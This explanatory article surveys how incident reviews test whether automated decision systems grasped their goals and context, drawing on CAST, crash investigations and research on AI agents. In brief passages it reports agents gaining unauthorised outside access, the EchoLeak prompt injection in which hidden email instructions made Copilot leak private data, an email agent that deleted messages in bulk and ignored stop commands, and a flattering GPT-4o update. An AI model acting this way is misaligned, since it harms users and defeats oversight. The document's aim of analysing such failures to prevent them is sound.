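# How incident reviews judge whether an automated decision system grasped the goals and context of its task

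## What it means for a system to grasp a task's goal and context

An incident review, or post-mortem, is a structured inquiry into what happened in a failure, why, and what should change. Aviation, medicine and software engineering all have established forms. When the failure involves an automated decision system (software that approves, refuses, ranks or acts with little human checking of each case), reviewers usually start by looking for a broken part, such as a dead sensor or a faulty line of code. Sometimes every part worked as its makers intended and the decision still harmed people. Reviewers then have to ask whether the system had information about what people wanted from it and the situation it was in, and whether it recognised that information and acted on it.

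In an invented case, a retailer sells a batch of electric heaters in November. An automated system handles the retailer's refunds and refuses any request that arrives more than 30 days after purchase. In late January the retailer learns that the heaters can catch fire, and it emails every buyer a recall notice inviting them to claim a refund. Four hundred buyers do so, but the system refuses all their claims as late, and some of the buyers go on using their heaters.

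The retailer had set the 30-day limit to stop people from using goods for a season and then sending them back. Buyers of a dangerous heater were the last customers it wanted to turn away. Four terms help to describe what happened:

- The **stated objective** is what people explicitly told, programmed or trained the system to do: refuse requests after 30 days.
- The **intended goal** is what the people responsible wanted the system to achieve, including what they never wrote down. The retailer wanted to pay fair claims and resist abuse. It also wanted fire hazards out of its customers' homes, though nobody had thought to put that in a returns policy.
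- The **context** is the set of facts about the situation, the people affected and the limits of the task that decide whether an action serves the intended goal. Here it includes the recall, the fire risk and the retailer's own invitation to claim.
- The **scope** is the systems, data and actions that the task authorises. The refund system may look up orders, approve or refuse claims up to £200, and pass a case to staff.

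Scope needs its own term because a system can serve the goal while exceeding its scope. If the refund system had detected the recall and paid the buyers from an account it wasn't authorised to use, the buyers would have been happy, but the retailer would still have had an incident. The problem is more serious with AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions with tools such as a browser or a command line. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security reporting for agents, describes cases in which agents exceeded their intended boundaries and gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

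### The purpose put into the machine

People worried long before modern AI that a machine's stated objective might differ from the goal its users intended. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that anyone who starts a fast machine they cannot easily interrupt should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsalable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival.

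These are thought experiments, which Wiener presented alongside folk tales about magic that grants wishes literally. He had no record of accidents to draw on. His strongest evidence was that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, checkers programs could beat the people who had programmed them. This counted against the comforting belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it.

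Wiener's other concern was that an off switch is useless to people who lack the information that would prompt them to use it. This concern gets less attention but matters just as much to a reviewer. He compared such people to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he receives no signal of where his limbs are. The retailer could have switched off its refund system at any time in January, but if its dashboard showed only the number of refusals and not the reasons for them, the retailer had no cause to do so.

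### Grasp as something reviewers can test

In an incident review, "grasp" has to mean something that someone can check. Here, a system grasps a fact or a goal when it received the information, identified what it meant for the task, and acted in a way that depended on it. Input logs can establish whether the system received the information. To test whether it identified the meaning, reviewers can look at what it recorded at the time or question it about the same situation. Testing whether the action depended on the information requires changing the fact, holding everything else constant, and seeing whether the action changes.

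None of this requires human-like understanding. A ten-line program passes all three tests for recalls if it looks up a recall list before checking the date. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) similarly treats an agent's "cognitive errors" as observable flaws in its behaviour, without assuming human-like cognition behind them.

A system's grasp of goals is harder to judge than its grasp of facts. The ten lines don't include the retailer's reason for limiting returns, so a reviewer can't test for it and has to ask whether the people who wrote the rule designed it to serve that purpose well enough. A language model takes instructions in ordinary prose and can often answer questions about their purpose, so the reviewer can test the model as well as examine its makers' work.

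A good result is weak evidence that a system grasped its task. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested seventeen fast decision systems, most of which score a list of options without writing any reasoning, and one slower reasoning model. They used 19,663 situations from simulated households, customer-service policies, web navigation, coding and other tasks. For each situation, they asked for the next action and separately asked factual questions, such as whether the last action had succeeded. When the six most accurate systems got at least one fact wrong, they still chose the right action in 62 to 70% of cases. The heater retailer's system would also have looked faultless in any month without a recall. The tested systems' actions also often failed to depend on what they had read. When Li and colleagues edited a policy, the systems read the change correctly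 but acted on it in only 22 to 72% of cases.

### Four findings, four repairs

A review that runs these tests can reach four findings, a classification specific to this reference rather than a published standard. In the heater case, the four hundred refusals would look the same from outside whichever finding was correct, but the system would leave different traces in each case.

| Finding | What reviewers would discover | Repair that fits |
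|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | The retailer had told the system to refuse every late request without exception, and scored it on how little it paid out. The system had the recall list, but its objective gave recalls no weight. | Rewrite the rule and the score. |
| Information missing | The rule exempted recalled goods. The safety team kept the recall list in a spreadsheet that never reached the refund system. | Connect the list. |
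| Information not recognised | The system received the list. The list gave batch numbers, the order records gave product names, and the system never matched them. | Change the records or the software that reads them, and test it on recalled goods. |
| Information recognised but not acted on | The system tagged each order "recalled item". It applied the date limit before the exemption, so the refusals went out anyway. | Put the exemption first, or block refusals on tagged orders. |

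A retailer that mistakes one finding for another can spend a lot of money and fix nothing. Connecting the recall list doesn't help if the rule allows no exceptions. A more capable model still can't read a spreadsheet that nobody sends it, and training the system to spot recalled goods is wasted effort if it already tags them all. Even the right repair can be too narrow. A new line about recalls covers the heaters but not the next unwritten exception, such as a parcel that was lost in the post for six weeks.

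The findings can also occur together. The recall list may have stayed in its spreadsheet because whoever wrote the objective never thought about recalls, in which case a review should record both. With AI agents, a wrong objective can be hard to distinguish from missing information. An agent working from a one-line instruction, for example, may have needed only a sentence explaining what the instruction was for.

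### Telling "not recognised" from "not acted on"

These two findings are the hardest to tell apart, because in both the system received the information but did not act on it. Li and colleagues built 1,200 situations to distinguish them. Each had an ordered list of four rules with a default action, and a log that established eight yes-or-no facts, four of which the rules depended on. JEV, a commercial decision model, answered questions about those four facts almost perfectly. It chose the right action every time when given the facts alone, but 79% of the time when working from the raw log. In about half of its 251 errors, it skipped a rule that applied and used a later one that also applied, much like a refund system that applies the date limit before considering the recall exemption. When ordinary code applied the rules to JEV's own factual answers, with no new information, accuracy rose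 to 99.6%.

Extra facts helped little in less artificial situations. In a simulated household, JEV could report where things were but still fail to work out what to do next. Giving it the facts relevant to its decision raised its accuracy by about 5 points, while telling it the next sub-goal, such as going to the appliance or putting the object down, raised it by 16.

Reviewers who question a system need to ask about the facts that determine the right action. Suppose the refund system correctly reports the heater's purchase date, price and model, and refuses the claim. Those answers don't establish that it failed to act on what it recognised, because a recalled heater and a safe one could share all three facts and call for opposite decisions. Reviewers also need to ask about the recall. Li and colleagues state the condition formally, using G(s) for the set of right actions in situation s.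 The questions can support a diagnosis of failure to act on what was recognised only if at least one action belongs to G(s) for every situation s that shares the same correct answers.

A system's answers during a review may not show what it understood when it made its decisions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses how models reason about other people's beliefs and offers three explanations for the gap between what they know and what they do. A model may lack the capacity, may have it but not use it unprompted, or may hold the relevant representation without linking it to its choice of action. The second possibility can mislead investigators, because a system that answers "yes, that heater is on the recall list" in February may never have made the connection while it was refusing claims in January.

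Some researchers look inside the model instead. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model move through a small grid with a key and a locked door. They used its internal activity to estimate where it "believed" it was, and its choices to estimate how much it valued each position. The value a move is expected to lose splits exactly into two parts, R + I. R is the value lost compared with the best single move under the model's own belief, and I is the value the model could have gained by knowing its true state. Because the prompt showed the whole grid, a large I suggests that the model did not recognise information it was given, and a large R suggests that it did not act on information it had recognised. After the model had written out its reasoning, R fell from 0.467 to 0.268 while I rose from 0.214 to 0.314, so its moves fitted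 its beliefs better but those beliefs had become vaguer.

Okcu and colleagues' idea is more useful than their numbers, which come from one model on one grid layout. Their estimate of the model's values predicted only 29% of its moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with about 25% for guessing among four directions. They also say that their measurements do not identify the cause of each failure.

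In a medical triage test, a model's answers missed many hazards that could be detected from its internal activity. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave a small 2024 model 400 patient cases, 144 of which doctors had judged hazardous. The model's answers flagged 65 of the 144, or 45%. A simple classifier that the researchers trained on the model's internal activity separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, meaning that it would rank a random hazardous case above a random harmless one about 98% of the time. Basu and colleagues call the difference a 53-point gap between knowledge and behaviour, but this subtracts a detection rate from a measure of ranking. Because the classifier learned from the doctors' labels, its success shows that the model's internal activity contained signs of the hazards, but not whether the model treated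 them as hazards. Finding these signs also didn't allow the researchers to correct the model's answers reliably. Their best attempt to steer its internal activity corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but caused the model to miss 4 of the 65 it had detected.

A review should also check whether the decision was wrong. Li and colleagues report that the reasoning model, GPT-6.1, made 85% of its errors after answering every factual question correctly. In one of their simulators, 96% of the actions marked as errors in such cases were equally good choices that the answer key had left out.

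### Learning from a failure and assigning blame

Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of guidance for the engineers who keep the company's services running, describes a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the response, the root causes and the follow-up actions. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the main goal of the analysis is to prevent future incidents. Near misses are worth reviewing for the same reason, although definitions of an incident differ on whether they count. If a clerk had spotted the first refused heater claim and paid it by hand, the retailer would still have had the same gap to find, but nobody would have been at risk of a fire.

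It also determines which records to keep. Sidhu and colleagues want organisations to preserve records of design changes, approval routes, how people used the system, what an agent did, and when its task or permissions changed. If the retailer has overwritten January's data feed, its reviewers may never learn whether the recall list was missing or the system failed to match it.

A court handling the heater case would ask who owed the buyers a duty, whether they breached it and what they should pay. Reviewers would ask why the claims failed and how to prevent a repeat, even if nobody could sue. Aviation rules separate the two kinds of inquiry. The *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015), from the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and requires any proceedings over blame or liability to be separate. Section 61 of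 Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes the same distinction, though the published text marks it as prospective. The inspectors' purpose would be to understand and reduce the risks of automated vehicles, and establishing blame or liability for a particular incident would be "no part of that purpose".

The practical argument for the separation is that people who expect punishment hide problems. Google therefore asks its reviewers to assume that everyone involved had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. This assumption makes sense for staff, but reviewers cannot extend it to the software, because the review has to find out whether the system had the information it needed and did the right thing with it.

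A review can set blame aside and still examine the part people played. A finding that the objective was wrong leads directly to whoever wrote it, but a reviewer learns very little from the name alone. The retailer can do more with an account of what that person knew about recalls in November and who else read the rule before it went live.

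## Methods of accident analysis and what they ask about goals and context

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), a method for finding out what each person involved in an accident knew and why they acted as they did. Analysts have applied it to chemical explosions, air crashes and, more recently, incidents involving AI.

Safety engineers have traditionally explained an accident as a chain of failures: a valve sticks, an alarm stays silent, an operator misses a step. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that this leaves out a growing number of accidents in which each part works as designed and the harm comes from how the parts interact. Software causes losses by doing what its developers intended in circumstances where that is unsafe, and rarely by breaking the way a valve does. Leveson attributes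 most software-related losses to the requirements, because developers made a false assumption about the equipment or the job, or never provided for a state the equipment could get into, as the heater retailer never provided for a recall.

CAST therefore treats safety as a control problem. A controller is any person, organisation or program that acts on something and receives feedback about it. Each controller works from a **process model**, an internal picture of what it controls. A pilot's model includes her beliefs about where the aircraft is, while a program's may be only a few variables. Even a competent controller can do serious harm if its model is wrong, whether because the model was faulty from the start or because feedback is missing, late or false.

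Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion of a reactor at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands, during a restart after maintenance. The operators kept adding heat when the reactor was already too hot. They thought it was starting too slowly, and their displays didn't show how fast the temperature was rising. Everyone, including the plant's designers, believed that the ethylbenzene used to warm the reactor could not react with the catalyst inside it. Tests had once shown this, but nobody had repeated them after the catalyst's composition changed. Similar incidents had already happened at other Shell sites without an explosion, so people elsewhere in the company had evidence that the belief was wrong.

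### The five steps, applied to an air crash

In 2006 a Comair flight crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, after its crew took off from a runway that was too short for the aircraft. Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot and human-factors specialist, analysed the crash with CAST, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* sets out his findings. The method has five steps:

1. Gather the facts. The analyst names the loss, the hazard that led to it and the safety constraint that should have prevented it, then lists the events without judging anyone. The constraint at Lexington was that aircraft must not operate on the wrong runway.
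2. Model who controls what. Nelson began with the aircraft and its crew, then added the airline, the control tower, the airport, the chart publisher and the regulators, with the instructions and feedback that passed between them.
3. Ask why each controller's decision made sense at the time. The analyst records its safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the flaws in its process model and the context in which it acted.
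4. Look for flaws in the whole structure, such as missing feedback or two organisations each relying on the other.
5. Recommend changes to the structure.

The third step produces most of the explanation. The crew believed they were on runway 22 when they were on runway 26. It was dark, they were short of sleep, and the two runways looked very similar from their position. Construction had changed the taxi route, but their airport chart still showed the old one and nobody had told them. The unlit runway might have warned them, but they had the impression that lights were out all over the airport.

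The airport had faxed a local notice to Comair, but Comair's staff left it off the crew's flight papers because they expected the airport's recorded broadcast to include such notices. The control tower had left some local notices off the broadcast. Reviewers who looked only at the crew would have recorded a pilot error and recommended more training, and the next crew would still have depended on the same broadcast.

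The course slides also distinguish available information from information that people can observe. The crew could have seen from their compass that they were pointing the wrong way, but Comair had no procedure for checking the compass heading against the runway. Under the four findings, the construction notice counts as missing information and the compass reading as information not recognised.

An analyst who knows the outcome tends to write about what people should have done, which the slides warn doesn't explain what they did. Like Google's guidance, the slides tell analysts to assume good intentions, and they list conflicting goals among the things to look for. Comair was in bankruptcy and pressing its pilots for large wage concessions, and the pilots were talking about this when they should have been concentrating on flying.

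Leveson separates the events that led directly to a loss, the conditions that produced those events, and the systemic reasons those conditions existed. Repairs aimed at the systemic reasons protect against the widest range of future accidents, but they require the most judgement from the analyst. In analysing the Moerdijk accident, she could only guess at some of management's reasons because the original investigators had not asked for them.

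Evidence that CAST produces better reviews is still limited. Leveson says scientific evaluation of the new tools is only beginning. The comparison she rates most highly tested STPA, a related method for finding hazards before accidents happen, at a fertiliser plant.

### When one of the controllers is an algorithm

In *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, Matt Walsh and David Schulker (2025) of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute examined 100 cases of actual or narrowly avoided harm from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported incidents. They sorted the cases into seven kinds of loss and fourteen hazards. The most common losses were death or injury and property damage, while others involved people's freedom, income or benefits. None of this was unique to AI. They think AI may differ in the unsafe actions themselves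 and how they come about.

They then worked through one incident in full. A health system used a machine-learning model to choose patients for a programme of extra care with limited places. The developers had trained the model on past insurance claims to predict each patient's future costs. Cost was a **proxy** for medical need, a measurable quantity used in place of the one people wanted to know. The programme automatically enrolled patients above the 97th percentile of risk scores, and staff referred those above the 55th for evaluation.

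A later analysis found that Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score. Some groups use fewer medical services than they need, so their past bills understate how ill they are. Walsh and Schulker's third step covers four controllers:

| Controller | Part in the loss | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Approved a model that predicted an imperfect proxy for need | They could not see how the model worked and had no feedback on how well it did in use. |
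| Engineers | Chose cost as the proxy | They knew little about the medical and social context, had no better measure of need and received no feedback from use. |
| Algorithm | Left some patients with complex needs out of the programme | It predicted future claims rather than future needs. |
| Doctors | Also left out patients with complex needs | The model assigned some patients automatically. The doctors trusted it, and showed a similar bias in their own choices. |

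The algorithm's row differs from the others because the algorithm had only a training objective and some data. An analyst can ask an engineer what she knew and what pressures she was under, and her answers may explain a choice that looks foolish afterwards. Once the analyst has established that the algorithm predicted claims, asking why leads directly back to the engineers who chose that target and the administrators who approved it.

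A reviewer also has to check an algorithm's process model against the intended goal of the task. A pilot's belief that she is on runway 22 is either true or false, but the care model's forecast of a patient's future costs could have been accurate and still have left out a sick person, because people treated the forecast as a measure of need. Accuracy tests on future costs would not have revealed this mistake. The finding is a wrong objective, because the stated objective was to predict cost and the intended goal was to find the patients who most needed help.

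At the fourth step, Walsh and Schulker found that doctors, administrators and engineers all lacked feedback about the model's decisions once it was in use. Walsh and Schulker suggest tracking the number of active chronic conditions among enrolled patients, which would have shown the disparity. The doctors and administrators also knew things about their patients that could have improved the model, but they didn't know how it assigned scores.

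They recommend involving subject experts and diverse panels in the design, predicting a different measure of health, publishing de-identified results, and considering a smaller role for the algorithm, such as advising doctors or auditing their decisions. They doubt that returning the decision to doctors would be enough, since it would work only if the doctors didn't share the model's bias.

Walsh and Schulker explain the engineers' choice partly by the lack of a better measure of need, yet they recommend predicting something like the number of chronic conditions. The explanation and the recommendation could be consistent if the engineers had only claims data and the hospitals held the rest. A full review would have to find out who had the better data and whether anyone had asked for it.

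### The right action for a different situation

David Woods, who studies how people work with automation, describes automation as literal-minded, meaning that it does the right thing for a situation other than the one it is in. When every component has worked, a reviewer can ask what situation would have made the system's action correct, and what could have shown that the system was no longer in that situation.

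The Schiaparelli lander crashed on Mars in 2016. According to slides published by IPA, Japan's information-technology promotion agency, the lander opened its parachute at 11 km. At 3.7 km, the unit that measured its motion reached the limit of what it could register. The software calculated a negative altitude, released the parachute and switched off the thrusters. The lander, built to survive an impact at 10 km/h, hit the ground at 300 km/h.

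Releasing the parachute and shutting off the thrusters makes sense for a lander that has reached the ground. The slides attribute the accident to inadequate requirements and state that no component failed, although a reader might call a saturated sensor a kind of failure. A lander can't be below the surface of the planet it is descending towards, so a negative altitude was evidence that the software's estimate was wrong. The software did not recognise this information because nobody had given it a way to treat an impossible reading as a warning.

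At Moerdijk, too, an automatic protection system followed its rule regardless of conditions elsewhere in the plant. When the liquid in a separation vessel rose too high, the system closed the route to the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas. This kept liquid out of the flare, as the designers intended, but it also trapped the gas building up in the reactor, and the pressure rose until the vessel burst.

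Woods's description also fits the care algorithm, whose scores would have been a fair guide to need in a population where equally sick people had equal medical bills. The description is less useful when an objective is wrong in every situation. If the heater retailer had scored its refund system only on how little it paid out, a reviewer would have found no situation in which that score served the customers.

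### Sorting the causes of an AI agent's failure

Investigators can read the altitude variable in a lander's software, but an agent built on a language model has no single variable that holds its interpretation of the task, and it may have read hundreds of pages before it acted. Ezell and colleagues designed their framework for such agents and sort possible causes under three headings. Sidhu and colleagues class this framework as a method for explaining single incidents, and the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy as a set of labels for classifying incidents.

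*System factors* are choices made in building the agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the agent's training data, the feedback it learned from, its learning methods, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and its scaffolding (the ordinary code that passes information between the model, the user and the tools).

*Contextual factors* are specific to a particular use of an agent: how someone defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information it could reach. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that normally looks up a customer's orders before giving advice. When the order service limits the agent's requests, the agent can't see the order history and gives generic advice.

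*Cognitive errors* are flaws in what the agent does with its inputs. Ezell and colleagues divide them into four functions and give an example of each, using a coding assistant whose task is to add payments to a web application through Stripe, a payments company:

- Observation: the agent fails to detect an input or give it enough attention. It overlooks an endpoint (an address where the application receives requests) that already exists, and plans a duplicate.
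- Understanding: it fails to identify what an input means for the task. It misunderstands what a subscription involves, so it doesn't realise that it must write code to bill customers automatically each period.
- Decision-making: it chooses badly among possible actions. It builds its own form for card details, although Stripe's ready-made one carries less security risk.
- Action execution: it carries out its choice badly, leaving out proper error handling as it writes the code.

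The first two correspond roughly to information not recognised, and the other two to information recognised but not acted on. Goals don't fit this match, because Ezell and colleagues' detailed list puts misinterpreting the intentions of users or developers under decision-making rather than understanding. An agent that knows how subscriptions work might leave out the billing code because it mistakenly thinks the user wants only a quick demonstration. The missing code would be the same as in their example of an understanding error, but telling the agent how subscriptions work would not fix the error.

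The cause could also be a vague request, which would be a contextual factor. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap. For example, they treat a badly chosen reward as either a system factor or a contextual one, depending on whether it is more useful to redesign the reward or to explain the task's goals better.

### Which records can support which explanation

Ezell and colleagues also match kinds of record to the factors they can help to identify. The table below condenses their version.

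| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| User prompts and outside information, such as web pages | | ✓ | |
| Scaffolding logs | ✓ | | |
| System documentation, change logs and artefacts | ✓ | | |
| Tool details, including access, state and errors | | ✓ | |
| The model's written reasoning | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| The model's responses and actions | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
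| Log metadata, such as timestamps | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Settings and access to the model, mainly for reconstructing the incident | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Cognitive errors have the fewest sources of evidence, and one of the main sources, the model's written reasoning, is unreliable. Ezell and colleagues note that it doesn't always match the reasoning that produces the model's actions. A false assumption in the written reasoning gives a reviewer a good lead, but a sensible explanation doesn't prove that the agent grasped the task.

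A reviewer also needs more information than the table lists. Ezell and colleagues don't tick user prompts or outside information for cognitive errors, perhaps because these inputs alone don't show how the agent handled them. But a reviewer can't show that the coding assistant overlooked an endpoint without first showing that the relevant file was among its inputs. If the scaffolding had cut the file off halfway, the finding would change from information not recognised to information missing.

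### Whether to say that software "misunderstood"

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) opens with a quotation from T. Cuyler Young, who complained that people pretend technology has a will of its own so that they can blame it and excuse themselves. The same complaint can apply to a review that says an AI agent "misunderstood" its task. The word describes software as if it were a person, which can make the software seem at fault. Readers may then stop asking who trained it, approved it and gave it access to the payment system.

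Leveson says that most accident reports label the actions of operators and software as failures and stop there. Reviewers of automated decision systems could come to use "the model misunderstood" as a convenient stopping point, just as accident investigators have used "pilot error."

Leveson herself writes of a controller's "beliefs", including a program's, so the objection can't be to every mental word. Her usage is safe because an investigator can find a conventional program's belief by reading its variables. Ezell and colleagues defend their own terms differently. They use the terms to suggest hypotheses, and they say that cognitive errors arise from system and contextual factors, so an analyst who follows their framework can't treat "misunderstood" as a full explanation.

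The cognitive categories are hard to apply to the care algorithm, because it received the data its designers intended and predicted what they had trained it to predict. A reviewer who decided that it had "failed to understand need" might lead engineers to build a more accurate predictor of costs, which could leave out the same patients. Ezell and colleagues' list of system factors includes feedback that specifies an undesirable proxy goal, so a reviewer could reach the right answer using their whole framework, but not using its cognitive part alone.

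It would help less with the administrators. Ezell and colleagues cite an aviation scheme, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which has separate levels for supervision and for the organisation, but their own detailed list has no entry for a manager who approves a model without seeing evidence that it works, or for a hospital that never checks the results. Anyone using it on an incident like this one would need to add the upper levels of a CAST analysis.

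Reviewers who avoid cognitive questions altogether have a different problem. Researchers reported EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Microsoft fixed it. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal private information without the user doing anything. A review of the designers' choices would find that the scaffolding didn't filter out the malicious input or the harmful output, and could rightly recommend better filters.

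Filters miss some attacks, so Microsoft would also want to know what happens when one gets through. Ezell and colleagues suggest that Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests, or may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Marking outside text more clearly might help in the first case but do little in the second. The public record isn't enough to determine which happened. Ezell and colleagues say that investigators would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning and the documentation of its defences.

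Investigators who look only at designers also assume that the designers' decisions will explain the system's behaviour. That assumption works for the Moerdijk protection system, which somebody designed to close when the liquid rose, but less well for a trained model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. The company suspected that several training changes had combined to cause this, though each had looked beneficial alone. No one had written a rule telling the model to flatter people, so investigators had to study its behaviour before they could say which design decisions mattered.

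A reviewer can choose a cognitive label carefully and still misidentify the fault. In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) recounts how a researcher at Meta told an email agent to suggest messages to archive or delete, and to take no action until she said so. The agent began deleting messages in bulk. A reviewer might reasonably write that it misread her intentions, which Ezell and colleagues would classify under decision-making. According to Huang, though, the agent's memory system had dropped the instruction. If so, the correct finding is missing information, and the repair belongs in the code that selects what the model receives.

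Huang wants reviewers to ask at what level people authorised an agent. Users approve a task, permissions apply to single operations, and the harm may come from many operations added together. By asking this, reviewers keep their attention on the people who designed the permissions. In the email case, they would find that nothing stopped the agent from deleting messages one after another, but they would not discover the lost instruction from this question alone. The lost instruction does not explain everything either, because the researcher sent several stop commands from her phone and the agent carried on until she ended the process by hand. A reviewer would have to check whether those commands reached the model before deciding that it had ignored them.

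## Official investigations of automated vehicle crashes

Crash investigators can often tell what information the software received, because an automated car logs what its sensors detected, how its software classified each object and what the car did next. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, uses such logs to determine the probable cause of a crash and recommend changes. As in aviation, its investigators do not decide who is liable.

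### The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software. An employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did with that information, and the table condenses its timeline.

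| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
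| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Directly in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and its "goal", meaning a guess about where a road user was heading. The goal depended on how the software classified the object. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of continuing along that lane. An object classified as unknown got no goal, and the software treated it as stationary.

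Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. A woman had been walking across the road for at least three seconds when, 2.6 seconds before impact, the software classified her as a bicycle and stopped using her earlier positions. A tenth of a second later, it had two positions for the bicycle and predicted that the bicycle would travel along the next lane, parallel to the car.

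The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their speed that they would cross mid-block, provided it kept classifying them as pedestrians, but it never classified this woman as one. The failure was therefore more complicated than NTSB's statement that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" suggests. NTSB's investigators blame the missing crosswalk for the failure to classify her as a pedestrian in one passage, but in another they treat identifying objects as a separate problem that is hard for any automated car.

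The two explanations imply different fixes. Adding a goal for jaywalkers helps only after the software has recognised a pedestrian, while keeping an object's earlier positions can help however the software classifies it. Uber made both changes after the crash.

The software registered that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but the car did not brake hard. Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, so they had programmed a one-second pause whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², about 0.7 g. During that second the software could check whether the hazard was real, or the operator could take over, though no alarm sounded to alert her. If the permitted braking could still prevent a collision after the pause, the car would use it. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually. The engineers had not programmed the car to brake hard just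 to make a collision less severe. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car was travelling at about 39 mph when it hit the pedestrian.

For most of the 5.6 seconds, the evidence supports a finding that the software did not recognise information it had. The sensors supplied a series of positions that traced a person's path across the road, and the software discarded the series piece by piece. In the last 1.2 seconds, the software had recognised the danger but, as designed, did not act on it. The finding that leads to a repair is therefore that the software had the wrong objective. Uber had programmed the car to brake hard only if this would prevent a collision. The people responsible presumably also wanted it to reduce injury when it could not avoid hitting someone. After the crash, Uber removed the pause and allowed emergency braking even when it could only reduce the force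 of an impact.

The software may also have lacked information. Uber used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. The company's trainers knew that people jaywalked on Tempe's roads, but its engineers had not built this into the software.

### What NTSB named as the probable cause

The NTSB mentions none of this in the first sentence of its probable cause, which is that the operator failed to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The phone was streaming a television show. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked back up about a second before impact.

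The NTSB's list of contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, and its lack of measures against automation complacency (people's tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails). It also included Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The list covers the changing classifications, the lost history and the suppressed braking only under "risk assessment".

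Eleven of NTSB's 19 findings concern Uber's design, staffing or management of safety, and two concern the operator's attention. Someone who read only the probable cause might miss this emphasis and recommend hiring more careful operators. NTSB addressed its six recommendations to Uber, Arizona, the federal road-safety regulator and the association of state motor-vehicle administrators.

The operator was a safeguard that Uber had weakened. Until the previous autumn, two people had ridden in each car, one to watch the road and one to make notes. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video unless someone reported a possible infraction. Even so, in the eleven months to February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Uber therefore had evidence before the crash that operators did not always watch the road, but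 it kept a braking design that depended on them to do so. The software left emergencies to an operator who was relying on the software to watch the road, a flaw that CAST analysts look for at their fourth step.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive. It then pulled forward and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

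Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical root cause and published a summary of Exponent's conclusions. Before the first collision, the car's software had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle. When the Cruise car hit her, the software misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact, so it selected a pullover to the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a mapping error kept the software from registering this. Exponent counted the mapping error as a contributing factor rather than a leading cause.

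Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact, because a car that stays where it is blocks traffic and may be hit again. Engineers therefore design driverless cars to move to a safer place when something goes wrong. Pulling over in this crash was another example of what Woods describes, in which automation does what would be right in a different situation.

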